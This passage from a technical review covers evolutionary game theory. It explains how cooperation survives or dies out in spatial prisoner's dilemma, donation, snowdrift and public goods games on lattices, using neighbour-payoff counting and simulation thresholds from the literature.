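Under noisy copying, players update one at a time and at random, so edges between cooperators and defectors never stay straight for long, and patterns don't freeze. Counting neighbours still explains much of what happens, but the thresholds have to be found by simulation.

Szabó and Tőke measured the cooperation thresholds for the weak dilemma in 1998, on square lattices with 200 to 1,000 sites a side. Each player played its four neighbours and itself. At a noise of K = 0.5, cooperators took over the lattice when T was below 1.2687 and died out when T was above 1.6644. At K = 0.1, they survived up to T = 1.8472. At low noise, the share of cooperators fell in blurred steps near T = 4/3 and T = 3/2, two of the thresholds found with best-neighbour copying, and the steps sharpened as the noise decreased.

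The complete takeover at low T is new, because best-neighbour copying nearly always leaves some defectors in place. Noisy copying removes them by making them move. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4T, while each of its neighbours earns only 4, including the point from playing itself, so eventually one of them copies the defector. The two defectors then have three cooperating neighbours each and earn 3T, while the cooperators around them still earn 4. If T is below 4/3, one of the two defectors soon switches to cooperation. If the original defector switches, defection has moved by one site.

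Szabó and Tőke saw small "gangs" of defectors wander over the lattice in this way. Gangs that collide can merge, and a gang can disappear when its defectors mistakenly copy cooperators who earn less. For example, at T = 1.2 and K = 0.5, a lone defector earns 4.8 and its neighbours earn 4, yet it copies a neighbour in about 17% of comparisons. Below the full-cooperation threshold, gangs merge and disappear faster than they split, until none are left.

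With eight neighbours and self-interaction, cooperators died out before T reached 1.4 at all three noise levels that Szabó and Tőke tried (0.02, 0.1 and 0.5). Under best-neighbour copying, the same neighbourhood gives the chaotic window from T = 9/5 to T = 2. Huberman and Glance found that this window disappears when players update one at a time.

### Without self-interaction

Most later studies leave out self-interaction and find much lower thresholds. Szolnoki and Chen (2021), in *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations*, give a survival threshold of T = 1.0655 for four neighbours at K = 0.5, compared with 1.6644 with self-interaction at the same noise. The one extra point each cooperator earned from itself therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the amount by which the threshold exceeded T = 1.

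Full cooperation is no longer reachable when T is above 1. Each defector in the earlier pair still earns 3T, but the cooperators around them now earn 3 instead of 4, so the defectors earn more at every T above 1 and tend to spread. In simulations at K = 0.4, defectors die out only when T is below about 0.95, which is outside the dilemma. Szolnoki and Chen likewise note that full cooperation is unstable at T = 1.03.

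### Why a straight edge is misleading

A survival threshold near 1.07 is surprisingly low given the payoffs on a straight edge between cooperators and defectors. A cooperator on the edge has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector facing it has one and earns T. This comparison suggests that cooperators should advance until T reaches 3.

But an edge can't advance all at once when players update individually. One defector switches, then perhaps the one beside it, and the edge develops steps. The diagram shows earnings around a step. The top row is all defectors, the bottom row is all cooperators, and the middle row has three cooperators followed by three defectors.

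```
T    T    T    0    0    0
3    3    2    2T   T    T
4    4    4    3    3    3
```

The defector in the angle of the step has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2T. The cooperator at the corner, immediately to its left, also has two cooperating neighbours but earns 2. If these two compare earnings, the defector is ahead at any T above 1, and the step tends to move back. The cooperator below the defector earns 3, which is more than 2T when T is below 3/2. In that range, the step tends to move forward if the defector and this cooperator compare earnings.

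Gaps are worse for cooperators. Suppose the middle row is all cooperators except for one defector. The defector touches three cooperators and earns 3T, while the cooperators on either side earn 2 and the one below earns 3. The defector therefore earns more than all three, again at any T above 1.

| Where they meet | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Cooperator ahead when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight edge | 3 | T | T < 3 |
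| Step, cooperator below the angle | 3 | 2T | T < 3/2 |
| Step, cooperator at the corner | 2 | 2T | never |
| One-site gap, cooperator below | 3 | 3T | never |

A defector always earns more than a cooperator with the same number of cooperating neighbours, so cooperators can win only where they have more such neighbours than defectors do. Along a straight edge they have two more, which is unusually favourable. According to EvoLudo, a website of interactive simulations, clusters can expand along straight boundaries but are vulnerable at corners and along ragged boundaries. Random updating keeps producing corners and gaps, so the actual threshold is much stricter than the straight edge suggests.

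### The price in the donation game

The donation game is even harsher for cooperators, because they also lose something to every defector they meet. Hauert and Szabó simulated it with four neighbours, no self-interaction and K = 0.1, and found that cooperators die out when the cost ratio u exceeds 0.02112. Since b/c = 1 + 1/u, cooperators survive only if the benefit of cooperation is more than about 48 times its cost.

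Calculating the threshold from a straight edge would again give a very different answer. On the u scale, a cooperator at the edge earns 3 − u and the defector facing it earns 1 + u, so cooperators should advance whenever u is below 1, that is, when benefits are more than twice the costs.

If a cooperator and a defector each have n cooperating neighbours, the cooperator earns n − (4 − n)u and the defector earns n + nu, so the defector leads by 4u whatever n is. A cooperator with one more cooperating neighbour than the defector leads by 1 − 3u. At the measured threshold, the defector's lead is 0.08 and the cooperator's is 0.94. Cooperators therefore die out even though their lead with one extra cooperating neighbour is about eleven times the defector's lead when both have the same number.

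Hauert and Szabó compare their threshold with the biologist W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection, in which natural selection favours helping a relative if the relatedness exceeds c/b. They cite a remark attributed to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that he would give his life for more than two drowning siblings or more than eight drowning cousins. At this noise level, lattice neighbours would need to benefit about 48 times as much as the helper loses, compared with just over eight times for cousins.

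However, the figure of 48 applies only to one lattice and one noise level. In the weak dilemma at the same noise, cooperators still survive at T = 1.03, whereas the donation game's threshold corresponds to T = 1.021. Changing the noise or the lattice makes a much larger difference.

### How much noise is best

Szabó and colleagues mapped the survival threshold of the weak dilemma over a wide range of noise K, without self-interaction and on lattices of up to 2,000 sites a side. On the square lattice, the threshold is highest near K = 0.32 and falls towards 1 as K approaches zero or infinity. At a fixed temptation between 1 and the peak, cooperators therefore survive only at intermediate noise. At T = 1.03, for example, this range is from about K = 0.08 to 1.15.

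Too much noise is harmful because, when K is very large, every comparison is close to a coin toss, and cooperators lose the benefit of their higher earnings inside clusters. The step in the edge suggests why too little noise is also harmful. At T = 1.05, the defector in the angle earns 2.1, which is 0.1 more than the corner cooperator and 0.9 less than the cooperator below it. The table gives the probability that the lower earner in each pair copies the higher earner when the two are compared.

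| Noise K | Corner cooperator copies the defector | Defector copies the cooperator below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 95% |
| 5 | 50% | 54% |

With almost no noise, a payoff lead of 0.1 affects copying as much as a lead of 0.9, and the step is as likely to move back as forward. At K = 0.3, the smaller lead has little effect but the larger one still matters, so the step tends to advance. At K = 5, neither lead has much effect. Of these three noise levels, only K = 0.3 allows cooperators to survive at T = 1.05.

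Moderate noise thus helps cooperators because defectors win many of their contests along an edge narrowly, while cooperators win theirs by wide margins. This explanation is incomplete because defectors also win some contests easily, such as those against a cooperator that juts out alone from an edge and earns 1 while the defectors on either side earn 2T. The calculation also covers only single comparisons, whereas survival depends on how whole clusters grow and break up.

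The same reasoning suggests that noise should help cooperators less with self-interaction. At T = 1.7 in Szabó and Tőke's version, the defector in the angle earns 3.4, which is 0.4 more than the corner cooperator and 0.6 less than the cooperator below. These leads are too similar for noise to erase one and preserve the other. A defector in a one-site gap leads the cooperator below it by 1.1, more than either of those leads. In their results, raising K from 0.1 to 0.5 does lower the survival threshold, from 1.8472 to 1.6644.

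### Why triangles help

The collapse at zero noise does not happen on every lattice. Szabó and colleagues compared the square lattice with two others on which each player also has four neighbours. One was the kagome lattice, made of triangles joined at their corners, so that every player belongs to two triangles. On this lattice, the survival threshold is 3/2 at zero noise and falls steadily as noise increases, so noise only makes it harder for cooperators to survive.

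The 3/2 follows from counting neighbours. Suppose the three players of one triangle cooperate and everyone else defects. Each cooperator earns 2. It also belongs to a second triangle, whose other two members are defectors that earn T each. One of them copies the cooperator. The new cooperator has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 1, so it could easily switch back. But it also raises the original cooperator's earnings to 3, and the remaining defector in that triangle neighbours both cooperators and earns 2T. As long as 2T is below 3, this defector can copy the original cooperator and complete a second triangle of cooperators. All three members then earn at least 2, the defectors outside earn T, and the process can start again.

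On the square lattice, the same sequence fails at its second step. Suppose a 2 by 2 block of cooperators, each earning 2, gains a new member when a defector directly above it switches. The cooperator below the new one now earns 3. The defector next to the new cooperator, also directly above the block, now has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2T. Those neighbours earn only 1 and 2, and the cooperator earning 3 is not among them, so at low noise the defector spreads into the block instead of joining it. A triangle helps because it makes the defector whose payoff has just risen a neighbour of the cooperator whose payoff has also just risen.

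The third lattice has more triangles than the kagome lattice, but its thresholds are almost the same as the square lattice's, including the fall to 1 at zero noise. It consists of groups of four players who are all neighbours of one another, and each player has one further neighbour in another group. Half of all pairs of a player's neighbours are themselves neighbours, compared with a third on the kagome lattice and none on the square lattice. The triangles overlap within each group but don't connect one group to the next, so cooperation can't spread across the lattice from triangle to triangle.

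Szabó and colleagues conjecture that cooperators can survive at zero noise only where overlapping triangles form a chain through the whole system. Their preliminary results for other structures mostly agree. Cooperators survive at zero noise on the triangular lattice, on the square lattice with eight neighbours, and on a random network made of triangles that share corners. They die out on the honeycomb and cubic lattices, which have no triangles. The exception is a line on which each player has two neighbours on either side. It has a chain of triangles, but the population switches abruptly from full cooperation to full defection as T rises, with no coexistence in between.

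One of their supporting examples looks more like a counterexample. They report that cooperators survive at zero noise on the body-centred cubic lattice with eight neighbours, and count this lattice among the structures with connected triangles. But players at cube centres neighbour only players at cube corners, and vice versa, so two neighbours of the same player are never neighbours of each other and the lattice has no triangles. If the simulation result is right, chains of triangles are not the only way to sustain cooperation without noise.

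### What happens near the survival threshold

Just below the survival threshold, the few remaining cooperators live in scattered colonies. Szabó and Tőke describe how the colonies constantly change position, size and shape. Colonies can split, merge or vanish. Hauert and Szabó saw the same behaviour in the donation game. Cooperators survive as long as new colonies form quickly enough to replace the ones that disappear.

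An epidemic behaves similarly. Infection passes only between neighbours, infected sites recover, and once nobody is infected the disease cannot return. In the lattice game, cooperation corresponds to infection and a return to defection corresponds to recovery. Physicists call this type of transition directed percolation, after models of a liquid seeping in one direction through a porous material with randomly blocked channels, where the direction of flow corresponds to time in the game.

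Transitions of this type share a mathematical signature. Close to the survival threshold T*, the share of cooperators follows

share ∝ (T* − T)^β,

where the exponent β is about 0.58 in two dimensions, whatever the details of the model. When defectors are the ones dying out, their share should follow the same law near the full-cooperation threshold. The measured exponents fit well.

| Game | Noise K | Who dies out | Threshold | Exponent β |
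|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak dilemma, self-interaction | 0.1 | cooperators | T = 1.8472 | 0.56 ± 0.03 |
| Weak dilemma, self-interaction | 0.5 | cooperators | T = 1.6644 | 0.59 ± 0.03 |
| Weak dilemma, self-interaction | 0.5 | defectors | T = 1.2687 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |
| Donation game | 0.1 | cooperators | u = 0.02112 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |

The exception was the extinction of defectors at K = 0.1, where Szabó and Tőke found no clear power law. They attribute this to the low noise, at which the rates of wandering, splitting and merging change very unevenly with T. When they raised K to 0.5, the expected law appeared.

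All these games have the same exponent but different thresholds, so the threshold cannot be inferred from the transition's class alone. The class does determine how hard the threshold is to locate. The typical distance over which players' strategies are correlated grows as (T* − T)^−0.73, and the time the population needs to settle grows as (T* − T)^−1.3. Getting ten times closer to the threshold makes the correlated regions more than five times as wide and the settling time about twenty times as long. Widening the lattice in proportion requires almost thirty times as many sites, so the simulation takes nearly 600 times as many updates. The share of cooperators also falls to about a quarter of its previous value, which makes accidental extinction more likely.

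This is why simulations near the threshold need large lattices and long runs. Hauert and Szabó increased the lattice from 400 to 1,000 sites a side as they approached the threshold, and the averaging time from 10,000 to 1 million Monte Carlo steps. Szolnoki and Chen typically used 600 sites a side and 50,000 steps, with extra checks near the transitions. Researchers can't simulate the exact point of extinction, but they can estimate it to four decimal places by measuring the share of cooperators at several values of T or u and finding the threshold that makes the points fit the power law. A small lattice or a short run can still show that cooperators do well far below the threshold, but it can't determine the threshold to three decimal places.

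Cooperation dies out differently on random networks. When Hauert and Szabó gave each player four partners drawn from the entire population, the share of cooperators fell linearly to zero, with an exponent of 1, and cooperators survived at higher cost ratios than on the square lattice. A lattice with 3% of its links rewired at random gave results in between. Under best-neighbour copying, however, Segovia-Martin found that cooperation failed at a much lower temptation with random partners than on the lattice. That comparison used eight neighbours and a different game, but together the results give reason not to assume that a lattice is the best structure for cooperators under every copying rule.

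### How one cluster takes over

In the measurements so far, cooperators started out scattered over the whole lattice. A harder test is whether one small cluster can spread when everyone else defects. In *Spatial Invasion of Cooperation*, Langer, Nowak and Hauert (2008) found that a successful invasion has two stages. Cooperators and defectors first reach a local balance in and around the original cluster. This mixed region then expands at a steady rate, and the proportion of cooperators inside it is a good estimate of the final proportion across the whole lattice.

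Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, studied the same process in the donation game with eight neighbours. Their players copied only neighbours who earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. The edge of the cooperators' region advances steadily in two dimensions, so the number of cooperators grows with the square of time until they reach the boundary of the lattice.

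When the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is above about 17, cooperators spread as one connected cluster with strips of defectors inside it. At lower ratios, defectors cut the cluster into separate pieces, which become smaller and remain compact. Cooperators still make up more than half the settled population at b/c = 10, but their share drops quickly below that ratio, and every invasion fails below about 6.7. This survival threshold is u ≈ 0.18 in this report's notation. Fu and colleagues give it as 0.15 because they define the ratio as c/b.

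That is far more lenient than the ratio of 48 in Hauert and Szabó's simulations. Two differences probably contribute. The eight-neighbour lattice has connected triangles, unlike the four-neighbour one. And when the chance of copying is proportional to the difference in earnings, players seldom act on the small differences that favour defectors at the steps in an edge. Neither study's simulations separate the two effects, but Fu and colleagues report that their results hold up when players use noisy copying instead, which suggests that the neighbourhood matters more.

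The size of the initial cluster matters most near the threshold. Fu and colleagues started with squares of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 or 15 by 15 cooperators on a 125 by 125 lattice, ran each case 1,000 times, and counted an invasion as successful if cooperators reached the boundary. The chance of success declined gradually for small squares as conditions worsened, but for large ones it stayed close to 100% until the threshold and then dropped abruptly. Chance can wipe out a small cluster before it begins to grow steadily, even where cooperators would do well once established.

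Fu and colleagues estimate that, near the threshold, the smallest cluster that can sustain cooperation has about 60 players, compared with nine under best-neighbour copying. This estimate is based on the average size of clusters in settled populations, with larger clusters given more weight, so it isn't the number of cooperators needed to start an invasion. In one of their examples close to the threshold, an invasion that began with a 5 by 5 square of cooperators reached the boundary.

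If a single cluster can take over, as in these invasions, the initial share of cooperators affects the final outcome on a large lattice only through whether at least one viable cluster forms. A random starting pattern on a large enough lattice will always contain some viable clusters, but one on a small lattice with few cooperators may not. If 50% of players cooperate at the start, a given 2 by 2 block consists entirely of cooperators with a probability of 1 in 16, so a lattice of 10,000 sites has about 600 such blocks. At 15% it has about five, and at 5% usually none.

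*Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior* reports a similar pattern in 100 simulations for each initial share of cooperators, on a lattice where each player has four neighbours. Runs that began with more than about 15% cooperators always ended in coexistence. Most runs that began with fewer ended in full defection, but a few reached coexistence, as one would expect if survival depended on a few lucky clusters.

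### When clustering does not help

Clustering helps cooperators less reliably in the snowdrift game, which is closely related to the prisoner's dilemma. A snowdrift blocks the road for two drivers, and either of them can shovel. Clearing the road costs c and is worth b to each driver. If both shovel, they split the cost and earn b − c/2 each. If only one does, the shoveller earns b − c and the other earns b. If neither does, both earn nothing. A driver is therefore better off shovelling alone if the other refuses, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the best reply to a defector is to defect.

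Fu and colleagues rescale the payoffs with a single number, v = c/(2b − c):

R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + v, S = 1 − v.

In a well-mixed population where a fraction x cooperates, a cooperator's average payoff is x + (1 − x)(1 − v) and a defector's is x(1 + v). The two are equal at x = 1 − v. Each strategy does better when its share is below this balance, so cooperators and defectors coexist even without a lattice.

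Cooperation on the lattice can be higher or lower than in a well-mixed population. Fu and colleagues find that nearly everyone cooperates when v is below about 0.1. Between 0.1 and the survival threshold, the share of cooperators is often more than ten percentage points lower than in a well-mixed population. Above the threshold, no cooperators remain. Hauert (2006) likewise concludes in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* that spatial structure is often detrimental to cooperation.

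Neighbour counting predicts the survival threshold in the snowdrift game well, even with random updating. A lone cooperator earns a total of 8(1 − v) from its eight defecting neighbours. Each of those neighbours touches one cooperator and earns 1 + v. The cooperator is ahead when 8(1 − v) exceeds 1 + v, which gives v < 7/9, or about 0.78. This threshold corresponds to a benefit only 8/7 of the cost. The simulations agree closely, and the size of the initial cluster makes no difference, because survival depends on whether a single cooperator can earn more than its neighbours. At v = 0.78, a well-mixed population would still be 22% cooperators.

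In the snowdrift game, cooperators earn a payoff even from defectors, so they don't need to stay together, and their clusters become thin and branched as v rises. Fu and colleagues compared cooperators' neighbours in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator always has at least three cooperating neighbours for every defecting one, even close to extinction. In the snowdrift game, cooperators have more defecting than cooperating neighbours once v exceeds about 0.32. Those defectors earn 1 + v from each neighbouring cooperator, so the lattice often ends up with fewer cooperators than a well-mixed population.

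The weak dilemma lies exactly on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, since a slightly higher S would make it a snowdrift game. Fu and colleagues chose the donation game to avoid basing their comparison on this borderline case.

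## Group games and the critical enhancement factor

In the standard public goods game on a square lattice, each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on itself and one centred on each of its four neighbours. A cooperator contributes 1 to each group, or 5 in total. A player's payoff is the sum of its shares from the five groups, minus its contributions.

Because the groups overlap, a player gains more from some cooperators than from others. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, counted how many groups a player shares with everyone nearby. In this diagram, the player is in the centre:

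```
        1
    2   2   2
1   2   5   2   1
    2   2   2
        1
```

A player receives r/5 from each contribution to a group it belongs to. It shares two groups with each adjacent or diagonal neighbour, so it gains 2r/5 from each of these neighbours that cooperates. It shares one group with each player two sites away in a straight line, and gains r/5 if that player cooperates. A cooperator also gets back r/5 from each of its own five contributions, or r in total. When everyone contributes, a player's five groups receive 25 contributions, so each player earns 5r − 5 after subtracting its own five.

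### The standard thresholds

In simulations with noisy copying at K = 0.5, cooperators survive when r is above 3.74 and eliminate defectors when r is above 5.49. Perc and colleagues use 3.74 to separate harsh conditions for cooperation from lenient ones, and report that the share of cooperators changes continuously at both thresholds. *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2010) uses the same two values as its baseline. In a well-mixed population, the only threshold is r = 5.

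The lattice thus makes it easier for cooperators to survive but harder for them to take over. At r = 3.74, a contributor gets back only about three quarters of its own contribution, but cooperators persist because they live near other cooperators. Above r = 5, a contributor gets back more than its own contribution whatever the other players do, so there is no dilemma. Defectors still persist on the lattice up to r = 5.49, although they would vanish from a well-mixed population.

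Defectors persist because players compare their payoffs with their neighbours' payoffs, not with what they would earn by switching. Suppose that r is 5.2 and a single player defects. It earns 20.8, slightly less than the 21 it would earn by contributing. But its defection reduces each neighbour's payoff by 2.08, to 18.92. The neighbours tend to copy the defector because it earns more than they do.

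### Edges and lone defectors

The diagram gives the payoffs for any pattern. A cooperator on a straight edge counts 5 for itself, 6 for its three cooperating neighbours, 4 for two cooperators on the diagonals and 3 for three cooperators two steps away, a total of 18, so it earns 18r/5 − 5. The defector facing it counts 2 for its one cooperating neighbour, 4 for two cooperators on the diagonals and 1 for one cooperator two steps away, a total of 7, so it earns 7r/5. The cooperator earns more when 11r/5 exceeds 5, so r must exceed 25/11, or about 2.27.

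No other pattern is better for a cooperator than the straight edge. Cooperators occupy every site where they add more to that cooperator's payoff than to the neighbouring defector's, and none of the sites where they would add more to the defector's. When the enhancement factor is below 2.27, a defector therefore always earns more than a neighbouring cooperator, and cooperators must die out.

A lone defector among cooperators earns 4r and each of its neighbours earns 4.6r − 5, so the defector earns more than they do until r reaches 25/3, about 8.33. A lone cooperator among defectors earns r − 5 and each of its neighbours earns 2r/5, so the cooperator earns more than they do only when r exceeds the same value.

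The next table adds the steps and one-site gaps that random updating produces along an edge.

| Where they meet | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Cooperator ahead when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight edge | 18r/5 − 5 | 7r/5 | r > 2.27 |
| Step, cooperator below the angle | 4r − 5 | 2r | r > 2.5 |
| One-site gap, cooperator below | 22r/5 − 5 | 13r/5 | r > 2.78 |
| Step, cooperator at the corner | 3r − 5 | 2r | r > 5 |
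| One-site gap, cooperator beside it | 16r/5 − 5 | 13r/5 | r > 8.33 |
| Lone defector and a neighbour | 23r/5 − 5 | 4r | r > 8.33 |

The survival threshold is above 2.27 because the edges of clusters don't stay straight. At r = 3, the defector in the angle of a step has a payoff 1 lower than the cooperator below it but 2 higher than the corner cooperator, so cooperators tend to lose ground at the step. The two margins are equal at r = 10/3. At the measured threshold of 3.74, the defector trails the cooperator below it by 2.48 and leads the corner cooperator by 1.26. Cooperators need this advantage at steps to offset their losses elsewhere, such as beside gaps.

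The full-cooperation threshold is below 8.33 because defectors earn less when clustered than when alone. In a 2 by 2 block of defectors among cooperators, each defector earns 14r/5 and the cooperators beside the block earn 4r − 5, so the defectors earn less than these cooperators once r exceeds 25/6, or about 4.17. Between 4.17 and 8.33, a lone defector can spread to a neighbour, but compact clusters of defectors shrink. Whether defectors last then depends on how often small clusters split, merge and disappear by chance. Counting neighbours doesn't give those rates, so finding the threshold of 5.49 requires simulation.

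Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, followed such gangs in a simpler model, where each player has four partners drawn at random and earns only from the group it hosts. In that model, a lone defector earns exactly 1 more than its neighbours at any r, while defectors in larger gangs earn less than theirs once r exceeds 5. Without noise, a gang therefore alternates between one and two defectors and wanders through the network. Gangs merge when they meet, so on a finite network their number falls roughly in inverse proportion to time until one remains, which never disappears, however large r is. Removing the last defectors requires some noise, so that a lone defector occasionally copies a neighbour who earns less.

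### What the overlap contributes

Takiguchi and Nemoto's payoff rule also helps measure how much overlapping groups help cooperators. Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, tested both rules on the square lattice. When players earned only from the group they hosted, cooperators in small groups needed an r of about 0.915 times the group size G. For groups of five, that is about 4.6, compared with 3.74 when players earned from all five groups. Szolnoki and Perc scaled the noise with the number of groups, so it was equivalent in the two cases.

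When each player receives a payoff from only one group, the game is equivalent to a donation game. An r of 4.6 corresponds to a benefit-to-cost ratio of roughly 43, close to the 48 found in simulations of the pairwise game at similar noise. Sharing a pot among five players therefore does little by itself to help cooperators, and most of the improvement comes from belonging to several groups at once.

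Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, attribute part of this advantage to the return that contributors receive on their own contributions. Their clearest example is a star, in which one hub is connected to many outer players (leaves). Each leaf plays in its own group of two and in the hub's large group. Under death-birth replacement, leaves compete only with each other for the hub's site. They all receive the same amount from other players' contributions, so they differ only in what their own contributions cost and return. A contributing leaf pays 2 and gets back r/2 from the small group and almost nothing from the large one, so it makes a net gain when r exceeds 4.

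Wang and Su assume weak selection and average a player's payoffs over its groups. They say a population structure favours cooperation if a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than it would be by chance. In pairwise donation games, a star never favours cooperation, because a donor gets nothing back from its own gift. For the square lattice with groups of nine, their theory gives a critical r of about 5.79 under death-birth replacement, compared with 9 in a well-mixed population.

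The return on a player's own contribution also limits the threshold. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) calculates thresholds for networks made of groups. As players gain more neighbours, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio grows without limit in the donation game, but levels off at 3 in the public goods game with groups of three, where players get back as much of their own contribution as they put in.

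### Noise and indirect links

In groups of two, as in other pairwise games on the square lattice, cooperators do best at an intermediate level of noise. Szolnoki and colleagues found that when noise was very low or very high, the survival threshold returned to r = 2, the value for a well-mixed population. In groups of five, the threshold fell steadily as the noise level K decreased toward zero. Cooperators survived at a lower r/G in groups of five than in groups of two at every noise level, although they needed a slightly higher r/G to eliminate defectors.

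When Szolnoki and Chen multiplied all public goods payoffs by 0.266, which has the same effect as raising the noise K from 0.5 to about 1.9, the survival threshold rose from 3.74 to 4.33. For very high noise, Takiguchi and Nemoto derived a single threshold at r = 5 for their random network, with no coexistence on either side.

Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the difference between groups of two and groups of five to indirect links. On a square lattice, two neighbours of the same player are not neighbours of each other, but both belong to the group that this player hosts, so they affect each other's payoffs. These indirect links form triangles, which the lattice itself lacks. When the researchers tested this idea on a honeycomb lattice and a random network, neither of which has many triangles, larger groups changed the effect of noise in the same way as on the square lattice. On the triangular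 lattice, less noise already helped cooperators in groups of two, and larger groups only shifted the thresholds.

The table of edges suggests how this works. In the pairwise game, a defector in a one-site gap earns more than all the cooperators around it, so the gap tends to widen when there is little noise. In the group game, the cooperator below the gap also benefits from the cooperators on either side of the gap, because it shares two groups with each of them. It earns more than the defector whenever r is above 2.78, so gaps in the edge can close without mistakes caused by noise.

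Indirect links don't make all lattices equivalent, however. Flores and colleagues compared the square and kagome lattices in the group game at r = 4 with almost no noise. Cooperators settled at about 54% of the population on the square lattice and only 22% on the kagome lattice, although the kagome lattice, with its triangles, was better for cooperators in the pairwise game at low noise.

But cooperators did better from a small start on the kagome lattice. There, a cooperator and its four neighbours formed a cluster as likely to survive as any larger one, while on the square lattice the chance of survival kept improving up to a 3 by 3 block. When only 10% of players cooperated at the start, cooperation died out on the square lattice, which had 10,000 sites, but survived on the kagome lattice, which had 30,000. On a much larger square lattice, a few 3 by 3 blocks would form by chance even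 at 10%, so cooperation probably died out because the lattice was small, not because the threshold was different.

### Larger groups

Whether larger groups make cooperation harder depends on whether one uses r itself or r divided by group size. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, Hauert and Szabó (2003) simulated groups of several sizes and concluded that larger groups do make it harder, because cooperators needed a higher r as group size increased. The table also lists these thresholds divided by group size.

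| Neighbours | G | Survival, r | Survival, r/G | Full cooperation, r | Full cooperation, r/G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, in pairs | 2 | 1.675 | 0.84 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 8, in pairs | 2 | 1.735 | 0.87 | 1.94 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.48 | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 7 | 2.75 | 0.39 | 3.75 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 9 | 3.265 | 0.36 | 4.725 | 0.53 |

The ratio r/G is the share of a contribution that returns to the contributor from each group. In groups of five, cooperators survived when they got back at least 48% of what they contributed, while in groups of nine they needed only 36%. A larger group therefore needs a more productive public good, but its cooperators can survive a larger personal loss.

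These thresholds are much lower than 3.74 and 5.49 for the same groups of five, and full cooperation occurs well within the range of r where the game is still a dilemma. The copying rule was different, because players copied only neighbours with higher scores, with a probability proportional to the difference, and a player's score was reset whenever it switched strategy. A defector's lead over its neighbours therefore depended on how recently each of them had switched, so the payoffs calculated above don't apply. Defectors persist above r = 5 under noisy copying, but not in all public goods games on lattices.

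Szolnoki and Perc studied much larger groups, of up to 445 players. The r/G needed for cooperators to survive kept falling as groups grew, although such large groups might be expected to behave like a well-mixed population, where r/G has to reach 1. It fell most when players could copy only their four nearest neighbours, and least when they could copy anyone in their groups. Cooperators seem to benefit from collecting payoffs across a wide area while competing only with nearby players.

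Large groups also changed how cooperation failed. In groups of five at r/G = 0.74, just below the survival threshold, defectors advanced from the start until no cooperators were left. In groups of 301 at r/G = 0.24, cooperators at first replaced most of the defectors. But the few remaining defectors were in groups full of contributors and earned so much that they spread and eliminated cooperation. A short simulation of large groups could therefore show cooperators winning at a value of r where they eventually die out.

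### Empty sites and changing groups

In *Percolation threshold determines the optimal population density for public cooperation*, Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) left some sites of the lattice empty. On a full lattice they found the usual thresholds, at r/G of about 0.75 and 1.1. Removing players lowered both thresholds. Cooperators did best when about 62% of sites were occupied, just above the percolation threshold of 59%, the density at which a connected cluster of players first spans the whole lattice. On the triangular lattice, the best density was 55%, again slightly above the percolation threshold of 50%.

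Wang and colleagues attribute the optimum to two opposing effects. Empty sites shield cooperators from defectors, but too many break the population into pieces, so cooperators can't spread. When fewer than about 60% of sites were occupied, the survival threshold continued to fall, but cooperators could no longer eliminate defectors at any r, because some pockets of defectors had no cooperating neighbour to copy.

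Smaller groups probably account for part of the benefit. At a density of 62%, a player has 2.5 neighbours on average, so a typical group has about 3.5 members. Contributing to such a group raises a player's own payoff when r exceeds 3.5, which is 0.7 on a scale that still divides r by five. Some of the cooperation at low r therefore occurs because many players face no dilemma at that r.

The same problem affects a model in which players choose their groups. In *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices*, Miszczak (2025) gave each player a random selection of its neighbours to play with. When these selections were permanent, cooperators dominated above r = 3.5 if players chose from four neighbours, and above r = 4.75 if they chose from eight. The value of 3.5 is far below the usual 5.49, but a player who selects two neighbours hosts a group of three, where contributors get back the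 full value of their own contribution at r = 3.

Miszczak then let some "roaming" players select new partners during the game. When they chose partners from their neighbourhood, roaming made little difference or raised the r needed for cooperation, especially if many players roamed. When they could choose up to six or eight partners from the whole population, cooperation was higher with 10% of players roaming than with none, but with 40% roaming it rose more slowly as r increased than with none. The simulations used lattices of at most 64 by 64 sites and mostly ran for about 2,000 steps, and players in these comparisons updated simultaneously. The results are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to the exact thresholds.

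### A minimum number of contributors

In the games described so far, every contribution adds the same amount to the public good. Some goods, such as a village bridge, require a minimum number of contributors. Szolnoki and Perc (2010), in *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation*, studied an all-or-nothing version on the square lattice at K = 0.5. If a group has enough contributors, every member receives r, as though everyone had contributed. Otherwise nobody receives anything, and the contributors lose their contributions.

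With a minimum of one contributor per group, a few cooperators survived at very low r. This is because a lone cooperator activates all five of its groups and earns 5r − 5, while each neighbouring defector belongs to two of those groups and earns 2r. The cooperator earns more when r exceeds 5/3, or about 1.67, compared with 8.33 in the ordinary game. But a second cooperator nearby adds nothing to a group that is already active, so cooperators don't benefit from clustering and remain a minority. In an ideal arrangement, only one player in five would need to contribute.

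A higher minimum number of contributors makes clustering more useful to cooperators. At r/G = 0.6, where cooperators die out in the ordinary game, cooperation was highest at an intermediate minimum. In groups of 25, a minimum of 2 left cooperators scattered among a majority of defectors. With a minimum of 17, isolated cooperators died out quickly, but those in dense areas had enough contributors in their groups and spread until nearly everyone cooperated. With a minimum of 22, hardly any group in the random starting pattern had enough contributors, and cooperation disappeared within about 100 steps.

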